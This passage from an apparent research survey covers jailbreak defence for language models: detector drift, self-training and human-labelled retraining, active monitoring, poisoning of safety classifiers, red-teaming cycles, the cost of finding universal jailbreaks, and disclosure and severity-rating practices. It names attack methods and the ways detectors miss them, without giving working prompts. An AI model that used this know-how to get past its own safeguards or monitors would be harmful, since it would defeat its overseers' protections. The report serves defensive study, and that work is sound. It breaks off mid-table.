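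Mythos 5 shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, so adding a new classifier to Fable 5 doesn't change what the model can do for a Mythos user. For Mythos 5, Anthropic relies much more on choosing who gets access. This protection can fail even if nobody finds a jailbreak, for example if an unauthorised person gets into an approved organisation's account.

Hosting by other companies adds another delay. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, but said only that it would return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible". The delay didn't leave an unpatched copy in service, because Anthropic had suspended the model for all users. But if a developer patches its own service while a host keeps selling the old version, attackers can move to the host.

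Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can publish a safer version but can't make them install it. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 resisted the September 2025 jailbreak, for instance, but that didn't make the copies of Llama 4 Maverick still in use any safer.

Governments can't withdraw open-weight models by order either, as aicentral points out in *Investor and Informant*. Within a day of the Fable 5 suspension, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had announced GLM-5.2, a large model whose licence lets anyone use and modify it.

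How much an unpatched open model matters depends on what it can do. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. This supports Anthropic's claim that the bypass exposed little, but also means that blocking the technique on Fable 5 did little to keep that information from attackers. The patch is more useful for abilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have. Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight models to match those abilities within months.

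## Retraining attack detectors as attacks change

The classifier Anthropic trained for Fable 5 covered a technique the company already knew about. Attackers keep writing new prompts, so developers have to keep updating a detector for it to stay useful.

### Why a fixed detector gets worse

An attack detector learns to separate attacks from harmless requests using examples from one period, and the score it gives a particular prompt doesn't change unless someone retrains it. As people share new attacks and abandon old ones, more of the incoming prompts differ from those examples. Researchers call this change in incoming prompts drift.

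Attacks can change even when the model behind the detector stays the same. Attackers only need wording that exploits an existing weakness in the model and that the detector doesn't recognise.

Piet and colleagues measured how well a detector keeps working as attacks change, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained the detector on the first month of data, using the small open model Llama 3.2 3B, and left it unchanged. The share of attacks it missed (its false negative rate) rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

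These figures apply at a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning the detector blocked one harmless request in a thousand. Lowering the blocking threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, so miss rates are comparable only at the same false positive rate.

Even a false positive rate of 0.1% is high for a large service. If the service receives 10 million harmless requests and 10,000 attacks, it blocks 10,000 harmless requests, about as many as the attacks it stops. At 1%, it would block 100,000, or about ten for every attack.

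A detector can also fail suddenly. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama Guard 8B detector on 100 harmful requests, both in plain language and under three disguises. It blocked 72% of the plain requests but only 50%, 20% and 12% under the three disguises. The article's summary compares the 12% with a reported accuracy of 95%, but the 72% is a fairer comparison because it comes from the same test.

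### Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels

If people labelled every prompt each week, a developer could retrain the detector on correct examples, but this would be far too expensive for a large service. Piet and colleagues instead tried self-training, in which the detector supplies the labels:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the team trains a detector on them.
2. During the next week, the detector labels each new prompt as an attack or as harmless.
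3. The team adds these prompts to the training set and treats the labels as correct.
4. The team retrains the detector on the accumulated data and deploys it to label the following week's prompts.

A detector can learn about new attacks from its own judgments, but only if the attacks change slowly. Suppose a jailbreak changes a little every month, and each change lowers a fixed detector's score for it by 10 points. The jailbreak scores 90 in March and 40 in August, so a detector with a threshold of 50 misses it by then. A detector that retrains every month scores the April version at 80, flags it, and trains on it. The May version is then only one month's change from a version the detector has trained on, so it also scores about 80.

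If attackers went straight from the March version to the August one, the detector would score it at 40 and label it harmless. The next detector would then learn from that incorrect label.

In the 2023 data, attacks changed slowly enough for self-training to work as well as retraining on human labels.

| Detector | Attacks missed at 1% false positives | Attacks missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
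| Never retrained | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Never retrained, final month only | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels, final month only | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The first three rows are averages over the test period, so the detector that was never retrained has a miss rate of about 4% there, compared with 5.5% in the final month. Piet and colleagues repeated this main experiment ten times. The results with retraining barely varied, while those without it had a margin of error of two percentage points.

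### When the detector's own labels aren't good enough

Self-training lost most of its advantage when the team ran it with fewer resources. All figures in the next table are miss rates at a 1% false positive rate.

| Change to the method | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week of initial human labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial human labels, retraining every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
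| Retraining only the final classification layer | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| Using TinyLlama, a smaller model | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

In three of the four cases, the self-trained detector did worse than one that was never retrained. It also did worse when the team used a full month of initial labels but retrained it only on the half of the data with its least confident predictions, with a miss rate of 2.2% instead of 0.2%.

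Piet and colleagues ran these variations only once, so a difference of half a point could be chance. For instance, at a false positive rate of 0.3%, the detector with one week of initial labels and weekly retraining missed 2.7% of attacks, while the unchanged one missed 4.5%. The large gap between human labels and the detector's own labels is more convincing because it appears in every row.

About one in six prompts in the data was an attack, which may also have made self-training look easier than it would be in practice. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly label only about 20 of the 19,650 harmless requests as attacks, too few to matter much beside thousands of real attacks.

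In the service with 10 million harmless requests and 10,000 attacks, the same false positive rate would produce 10,000 wrong labels. About half the requests labeled as attacks in the next training set would then be harmless. A provider could use a stricter threshold for training labels than for blocking, but it would lose some of the unfamiliar attacks the detector most needs to learn from.

Self-training, in which a detector retrains on its own labels, has already made some malware detectors worse. *ADAPT* (2025) describes "self-poisoning", in which a detector mislabels unfamiliar data, trains on those labels and then makes more mistakes. According to *LFreeDA* (2025), these errors spread rapidly when drift is severe. *MORPH* (2024) reports a case in which self-training lowered a detector's already declining F1 score by a further 2.65%. (F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches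 with the share of its alarms that are correct.) *MORPH* also found that human labels for selected examples could reduce the problem.

Attackers can deliberately cause wrong labels. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that corrupting 1% of the training data of a classifier built with the rapid-response method could make the classifier miss up to 96% of jailbreaks containing a chosen trigger, or block every harmless request of a chosen kind.

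### How far the 2023 results apply

The attacks in *JailbreaksOverTime* are real, but most of their dates are partly simulated. For about 3,000 of the jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues took 76 exploits from the JailbreakChat website and randomly selected ten prompts for each day. Half the time, they favoured exploits with the most votes, to represent novices who use well-known attacks. Otherwise they favoured those gaining votes fastest, to represent experienced users who follow the latest attacks. They then combined each exploit with a different harmful request.

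Each exploit therefore appears about 40 times on average, so after the detector learns to recognise one, the same wording appears many more times with other requests. This is a reasonable model of people copying prompts from a popular site, but it's an easier test than one in which every attacker writes something new. The other 900 or so jailbreaks came mainly from online forums, and the team checked them by hand.

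Piet and colleagues also limited the test to human-written attacks that fit in one message and worked for many requests. They assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or didn't try to get around it. The 0.3% miss rate therefore shows that weekly retraining can keep up with slowly changing public prompts, but gives little evidence of how it would handle long conversations, automated attacks or someone who tests prompts against the detector until one gets through.

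### Testing what a suspected jailbreak can do

Self-training can't help much with an attack that the detector labels as harmless, so Piet and colleagues added active monitoring, which checks what a prompt does instead of whether its wording is familiar.

The monitor examines a prompt only if OpenAI's moderation tool flags the response as harmful, which keeps costs down by skipping most ordinary traffic. GPT-4o mini then separates the reusable exploit from the request, which it did correctly in 95% of test cases. The monitor combines the exploit with ten other forbidden requests, each from a different category of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model, Mistral 7B. If the responses cover at least five categories, the monitor flags the original prompt as a jailbreak.

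Counting categories helps exclude prompts that work for only one request. For example, a long story might lead the model to describe violence no matter which request the monitor inserts. All ten responses might then be harmful, but they would belong to the same category, so the monitor wouldn't count the story as a universal jailbreak.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses and missed 4.1%. (The article's introduction in one place gives 4.1% as the share it caught.) It caught only 81.5% of all attempted jailbreaks, because it does not flag attempts that produce no harmful response. On familiar attacks, the self-trained detector missed only 0.2% at the same false positive rate.

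Active monitoring did better than the self-trained detector on GCG, the search for strings of text by Zou and colleagues, and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that weren't in the training data. Among the prompts that produced harmful responses, the monitor caught 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN ones, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%.

These results are useful for finding new attacks, but the monitor still missed nearly half the AutoDAN prompts. Piet and colleagues attribute the misses to the separation step, which worked poorly when part of a prompt was nonsense. Using Mistral is another limitation, because the test could miss an exploit that works only on the provider's own model. Mistral also sometimes answers harmful requests without any jailbreak, which causes false alarms.

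The monitor also acts after the model has responded, so it can't stop the first successful use of an attack. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts use it to find new kinds of jailbreak and add examples to the detector's training set.

Using the monitor to make automatic decisions seems less worthwhile. When the team let it check everything the detector had passed as harmless, the share of attacks caught rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. For the service with 10,000 attacks and 10 million harmless requests, this would mean catching ten more attacks but blocking 10,000 more harmless requests.

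### A detector retrained on live traffic

The security company Sangfor involves people in retraining its commercial attack detector. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has updated the detector since April 2026. Some of the researchers work at Sangfor, so this is largely the company's account of its own product.

Each update begins when staff confirm a new type of jailbreak or a harmful subject that the detector doesn't cover. They collect at least 30 examples, and several language models use these to write about 4,000 more, half of them harmless. The harmless examples are needed because a detector trained only on harmful role-play would learn to block all role-play.

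The current detector then classifies each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the detector got wrong or was uncertain about, along with some of the easy ones, and trains a replacement on them. The replacement is deployed only if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drops by no more than five points on any earlier one.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. It failed twice on an attack that used a low-resource language, because the models that wrote the training examples were weak in such languages.

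Before retraining, the detector missed 57% of requests for help with illegal gambling. On role-play, it caught nearly all the attacks but also blocked 67% of the harmless requests. After retraining, it missed 1.1% of the gambling requests and 2.3% of the role-play attacks, with false positive rates of 1.5% and 1.7% respectively. The false positive rates come from tests built around each threat, so they aren't comparable with a rate for general traffic. Still, an outdated detector can block ordinary users as well as let attacks through.

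When Ming and colleagues also trained without the easy examples, F1 fell from 98.6 to 90.1 for gambling and from 98.4 to 89.4 for role-play. Piet and colleagues had seen a similar, smaller loss when they retrained only on uncertain prompts, which they attributed to incorrect labels. But Sangfor's system checks its labels before training, so wrong labels are probably not the whole explanation. Without easy examples, a detector seems to get worse at judgments it used to get right.

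Most of the test data came from Sangfor's own customers. The results are more credible because the final detector also scored between 92 and 97 on three attack sets that the team reproduced from published research and didn't use for training.

Sangfor still requires a person to approve each new threat, partly to make the training data harder to poison. Its automatic search for new harmful subjects alerts staff only after finding a group of at least 30 similar requests. An attacker who uses a new method a few times could easily stay below that number.

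### Keeping earlier defences

Retraining can make a detector worse at recognising old attacks, because training on new examples changes the weights it uses to recognise old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. If the language model itself hasn't changed, an old jailbreak that the detector no longer recognises will work again.

The simplest way to keep a detector from forgetting earlier attacks is to keep the old examples. Ming and colleagues train each new detector from the original base model, using all the examples retained from earlier rounds. The first threat Sangfor added was harmful requests in classical Chinese. Its detector's F1 score on these requests was 96.7 after that update and 96.2 after five more. Starting from the base model also lets the company discard a bad update without carrying its errors into the next one.

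The drawback is that the training set keeps growing. Piet and colleagues retrained on accumulated data for ten months without difficulty, but they expect the cost to become a problem over several years. Sangfor slows the growth by keeping only 50% to 70% of each new batch.

Yang and colleagues tried a detector that takes less computation to retrain. It updates only a small part of its weights, and only when a prompt differs greatly from its original training data. It needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against each new wave of attacks. At the end, its median F1 on the original kind of data was 85%.

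This approach fails if a new threat looks ordinary. When Ming and colleagues tested it on misinformation about territorial disputes, the detector flagged nothing as unusual and never updated, and its F1 score was only 18.8. They developed a competing system, but the reason for the failure is convincing, because false claims in plain language don't look like a jailbreak.

The main model can also forget its safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals during later fine-tuning as the same kind of forgetting, and reports that existing methods for preventing forgetting can reduce it.

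### Retraining against attackers who adapt

None of the results so far come from a test in which attackers changed their methods to defeat the updated detector. Some of Sangfor's customers may have done this, but Ming and colleagues don't report a separate test of it.

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) retrained the main model instead of a separate detector. They alternated between training an attacker model and training the main model to refuse the attacks that succeeded. They counted the attacker as successful on a request if any of eight attempts worked.

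| Stage | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|
| Original defender, before the attacker learns | 55% |
| Original defender, after the attacker learns | 73% |
| Defender after one retraining | 4% |
| Same defender, after the attacker learns again | 9% |
| Defender after two retrainings | 7% |

The attacker had no chance to adapt to the final defender, so an attacker who keeps learning would probably succeed more than 7% of the time. The test also used only 100 requests, so the fall from 9% to 7% is only two requests and could easily be chance. The drop from 73% to 4% is much more convincing. A separate attack that the team hadn't used in training succeeded 100% of the time at first, 96% after one retraining and 38% after two.

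Wang and colleagues started each retraining from the original model to limit forgetting. The model's average score on general tests hardly changed, but some individual scores changed a lot. Its score fell from 75.4% to 68.5% on a mathematics test and from 60.1% to 54.1% on following instructions, while one of its two coding scores rose from 28.7% to 42.7%. A developer would have to decide whether the extra safety was worth the losses in mathematics and instruction following. Using a separate detector would avoid those losses.

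In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested these defences against a stronger automated attacker that revises its approach after each failure. It succeeded more than 92% of the time against every defending model tested from Wang and colleagues' project and a similar one. The attackers and test requests differed, so the increase from 7% doesn't exactly measure the lost protection. But a model trained to resist one adapting attacker can still be vulnerable to another.

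Qi and colleagues used their attacker to train a separate detector. They disguised harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so that the detector couldn't treat every disguise as an attack. The detector caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine public test sets and allowed nearly all requests in six harmless sets. The attacker adapted during training, but the test sets are fixed, so the 95.0% doesn't measure how well the detector would resist an attacker that adapts to it.

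Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's production classifiers against people who could change their approach after each failed attempt. They compared four designs and counted an attack as a serious failure of the defense if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in enough detail.

| System | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused | Serious failures per million test queries |
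|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final system, with a linear probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The final system would refuse about 5,000 of every 10 million requests, a count that includes any real attacks, and it uses a small fraction of the computing power the older system needed. Red-teamers found one serious failure in about 1,736 hours of testing and 198,000 queries.

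One failure is too few to establish how much safer the final system is. At the older system's failure rate, the same number of queries would produce 3.7 failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Participants in the main programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but expert testers outside it did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

These tests compared different classifier designs rather than successive updates of one detector. They suggest that a better design can make attacks harder to find, but they don't show whether weekly retraining would keep up with the same red-teamers.

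## Red-teaming cycles and the reporting of weaknesses

Every time a developer retrains a detector, the deployed system changes and a team has to test it again. The team runs a replay suite, a stored set of known attacks, to catch old faults that have returned, because a search for new attacks can miss that last year's prompt works again. It also runs a fresh search to estimate what an attacker would now need to find something new.

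In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a cycle in which it reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and retests. The company also used over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It planned to continue automated red-teaming after launch.

### What should trigger a test

Deployed systems change at irregular times, so a fixed calendar is a poor guide to when to test them. A customer who tested OpenAI's chat-latest alias on 1 June, 1 September and 1 December 2026 would have missed two versions, though each was in service for more than six weeks.

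It makes more sense to test whenever something changes, and to add regular tests for changes that nobody announces.

| Event | Replay suite | Fresh search |
|---|---|---|
| New snapshot, or an alias that moves to one | All of it, on the old and new versions | Yes, before switching if possible |
| Edited system prompt | All of it, in the app concerned | A short one, longer if the edit changes what the app may do |
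| New tool | All of it, plus attacks hidden in material the tool can read | Yes, aimed at the new tool |
| New classifier or threshold | Everything the old classifier stopped, plus harmless requests | Yes |
| Newly published attack | The new attack, on every version in service | A short one, for variations |
| No known change | At regular intervals | Less often, because attackers' methods improve |

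A new snapshot needs both tests because it can lose its predecessor's protection, as Fable 5.1 apparently did, or have weaknesses of its own. Even a harmless-looking edit to a system prompt can greatly change an attack's success rate. A new tool gives attackers another place to hide instructions, and a test suite built before the tool existed won't contain attacks that use it.

A published attack is easy to test, and testing it is urgent because anyone can copy it. The red team should include older model snapshots in the tests, along with any model that takes over blocked requests.

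The number of times a tester should retry an attack after a patch depends on how often the attack worked before. Suppose an attack succeeded on 2% of tries before the patch and then fails 20 times in a row. An unpatched system would produce that result about two times in three, so the failures are almost no evidence that the patch worked. The tester would need about 150 failures in a row before the chance of seeing them at an unchanged 2% rate fell to about 5%. For an attack that used to work half the time, five failures are enough. A replay suite should therefore store each attack's old success rate along with its text. If a classifier blocks the attack, the tester should also vary the wording.

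Some organisations now run standing tests on many companies' models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs 17 benchmarks on new releases and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The company gets its attacks from public red-teaming competitions. For 54 models, it reports the chance that an attack seeking help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds in one attempt. In November 2026, the chemical-weapons figure was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

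These figures understate what a patient attacker could do, because attackers can try more than once. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. Gray Swan's prompt injection test allows up to 15 attacks, and within that limit the best model failed 2.3% of the time and the worst 94.3%.

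Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a similar index that combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index also scores how well models answer harmless requests, so a model can't get the highest score by refusing everything.

Customers can use these public results to choose a model, but they still need their own test suite, because nobody else has tested the model with their system prompt, tools and stored memory.

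### How long a new attack takes to find

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested models from most of the leading developers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, published in December 2025, Davies (2025) measured models' resistance by how long his team needed to find a universal jailbreak.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
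| One model, by type of request | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Latest models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The two figures in the first row suggest a roughly fortyfold improvement in half a year, but they don't measure quite the same thing. The team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes went more to repeating an attack than to finding one. If the team had ignored known attacks and looked for a new one, the older model might have lasted longer. On the other hand, Davies says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress. If the team improved during those six months, seven hours understates how much harder the newer model was to break. He calls time a "pretty rough metric", which seems fair.

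The second row is easier to interpret because the model is the same. Developers have put most of their effort into a narrow set of dangerous requests, so a system card that reports only on those will make the model look much stronger than it is on other requests. Someone who then posts an offensive response online is also describing the model accurately.

Customers can't assume that a more capable new model will be more resistant to attack. UK AISI ran a competition with Gray Swan in which people attacked many models, and compared the results with the models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly more resistant, but capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation. Davies attributes the large gains in resistance to targeted work such as separate classifiers and extra training.

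His team had found a jailbreak for every model it tried. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) describes the same pattern in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from later that month, in which searches took longer but every tested system was still vulnerable.

### What a new attack costs

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of the search for jailbreaks in dollars. The researchers, most of them at the nonprofit FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, largely from public sources. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team rewrote the public material because it expected providers to have patched the exact wording of well-known prompts.

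An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. This threshold is stricter than Cunningham and colleagues' and probably looser than Sharma and colleagues'. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), each model was tested with 1,000 attacks that software assembled at random and 500 that experts guided.

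| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | About $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | About $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues say the experts found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The difference per attack is larger, because the experts had half as many attacks. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%.

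However, the experts mostly succeeded in the same domains and on the same models as the random search. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the two searches' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer could therefore run the cheaper random search after every change to see which domains are weak, and use its experts only on those. This works only if the random search finds something, so it gives no such guidance for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

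The dollar figures are averages for someone using FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues found that other ways of estimating the cost changed the amounts but not the ranking of the models, so the ranking is more reliable than any particular dollar figure.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, overstates the result by claiming that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and most of the successful random attacks worked in only one. Even the expert-guided attacks included no universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

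Biology is also where Grok had improved. The experts had found ten universal biological jailbreaks on the earlier Grok 4.3 and found none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random search found more in total on the newer model. A customer who checked only biology would have concluded that the new version was safer.

### What it means to find nothing

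Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is a good result, but many working attacks could still exist. If three in every 1,000 such attacks were universal jailbreaks, a search of this size would still find none about 5% of the time. Assuming the 1,000 were a fair sample of the 100 million possible combinations, as many as 300,000 of them could work. The announcement says the result "is not a certificate of safety".

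UK AISI's tests of the same model show why. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's system card reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

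There are at least three possible reasons for the different results on GPT-5.6:

- UK AISI had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning that its testers had some of the inside knowledge or control that ordinary users lack.
- FAR.AI deliberately left out methods that revise an attack in response to the target. Defences generally fail more often against attackers who adapt to them than against fixed attacks.
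- UK AISI tested before launch, while FAR.AI tested in the week of 13 July, after the system card had appeared. OpenAI may have blocked some of the institute's attacks in between.

These explanations are compatible, and the published results can't distinguish between them. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted many low-effort attacks that anyone could assemble, but it failed against specialists with better access. Fable 5 also looks less secure against adaptive attacks, such as those in Franco's tree-search tests, though he counted individual harmful answers and didn't require an attack to be universal.

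Penligent points out that jailbreaks found with such access don't establish that every public interaction with GPT-5.6 can be jailbroken. Callahan therefore overstates the institute's findings in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* by presenting them as evidence that the safeguards "keep breaking" for everyone who builds on the model. The jailbreaks do show that the safeguards had weaknesses that a search restricted to fixed attacks could miss.

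A useful report of a null result would state how many attacks the team tried, what resources these required, what access the testers had and which methods they left out. Without these details, readers can't easily tell whether "no universal jailbreak found" reflects a robust model or a short search.

The GPT-5.5 case also shows how a test cycle can end before the final fix is verified. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after UK AISI reported the jailbreak. But a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version, The Decoder reports, so the public has no independent confirmation that the updates worked.

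### Where a finder can send a report

UK AISI has direct contact with the developers whose models it tests, but most people who find a jailbreak have no such contact. In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, describe the options these people had as of August 2026.

| Developer | Channel for reporting jailbreaks | Terms or response |
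|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No payment and no confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | Bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants only, with a confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for the same kinds of weapons | Accepted applicants only, with a confidentiality agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback button and legal complaint form inside the product | No promise of action |
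| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | A safety email address | An automated reply in the one case described |
| Meta | None named; its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | None |

Companies that don't accept reports of jailbreaks usually still accept reports of ordinary security faults, such as a way into another user's account. Someone who finds a jailbreak may also hesitate to contact the company, because trying to get harmful responses breaks its usage policies and the usual legal protections for security researchers may not apply.

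In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several extremely harmful responses, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

A company that doesn't reply to a report may still have acted on it. xAI, for example, may have added safeguards without announcing them, as the researcher behind the 23-model test suspected. But someone who reports an attack and gets no answer can't tell whether to keep it secret, warn other developers or try again, and has no way to arrange a retest.

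Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. They cite a 2024 warning by legal scholars that a company's record of its model's risks could later help someone prove negligence. That gives companies a motive to ignore reports, but the article has no evidence that any did so for this reason.

### Google's reason and the reply

Google does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. It says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on the reporting tools in its products instead.

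Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that repairs need not take so long, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The rapid-response experiments by Peng and colleagues support this, at least for attacks that resemble the examples. Google's description better fits repairs that change the model's weights.

A company can restrict access or watch for an attack long before it can fix the cause, but only if it knows about the attack. So even if Google is right about the repair, a feedback button may not be the best way to report the problem.

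The two authors tried Google's tools. A user can mark a response as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. The form for legal complaints includes a notice that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Both tools collect complaints about a particular response and have no place to explain the method that produced it. This is a serious gap when someone is reporting a weakness, because the developer needs to know which other inputs would exploit it.

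### Confidentiality and self-grading

The bounty programmes give finders a contact and possibly a payment, but restrict what they can disclose. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without its consent. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, responses, findings and communications.

Some secrecy is justified because a criminal could use a published jailbreak before the developer blocks it. But an indefinite ban on disclosure goes further than this requires, and it leaves other developers exposed. Many jailbreaks that work on one company's model also work on another's, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant may tell a second company about one.

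One proposal is that researchers should be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, while keeping the full prompts and harmful responses confidential. Under the same proposal, agreements should also allow reports to governments and other affected developers. It seems sensible to keep the prompts secret even after a fix, because the same text may still work on copies of the model that the fix didn't reach.

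Strict terms can also drive people away. Some finders publish their jailbreaks on social media instead of signing. Anthropic has warned that a finder with no legitimate, well-paid way to report an attack may sell it on the black market. When OpenAI ran a bounty programme for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected to the confidentiality agreement and the lack of an appeal for rejected submissions.

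The developer usually decides how serious a reported weakness is, often using criteria that finders can't see. Developers like to advertise how well their models withstand testing, so they have a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Established testers face the same problem. Gleave writes that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

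FAR.AI would probably gain influence if developers had to accept more outside testing, so its chief executive has a stake in the question. But the confidentiality terms he and Barton-Cooper quote are the companies' own, and anyone can check that a company offers no reporting channel.

Their article treats Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 as a better approach. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak, report it to other affected companies, and discuss it publicly after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic started the programme after the government suspended the model, so the authors conclude that outside pressure did more to bring it about than the severity of the risk. The timing supports this, as do the restrictive terms Anthropic has kept in its programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks.

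### A scale for severity

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale at the same time, to give developers and governments a common way to describe a jailbreak. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
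- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone who already has the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which can rise but can't fall.

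The assessor can raise the level if no near-term mitigation exists, for instance because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that would take a long time to patch. The assessor can also raise it if a single response is dangerous enough on its own, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other unresolved ones. Only the first of these reasons concerns how long a weakness will last. Including it also partly concedes Google's argument, since it means accepting that some jailbreaks do take a long time to fix.

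Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw just before then, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have rated highly. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, even though the model's behaviour is the same, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

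A persistent jailbreak needs a new rating periodically, and whenever it still works on a new model. Its capability gain falls as other tools improve, while its discoverability rises if the technique leaks. Its severity can also rise sharply when a developer releases a more capable model, because a prompt that extracted only common knowledge from one version could extract expert help from the next.

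The scale also reflects Anthropic's position in the dispute over Fable 5, since the Amazon bypass would presumably rate CJS-0 by Anthropic's account. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is reasonable, but someone other than the developer should check the comparison.

### What the industry version changed

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Like Anthropic's draft, it covers attacks on cybersecurity safeguards. Kumari reports that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

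| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
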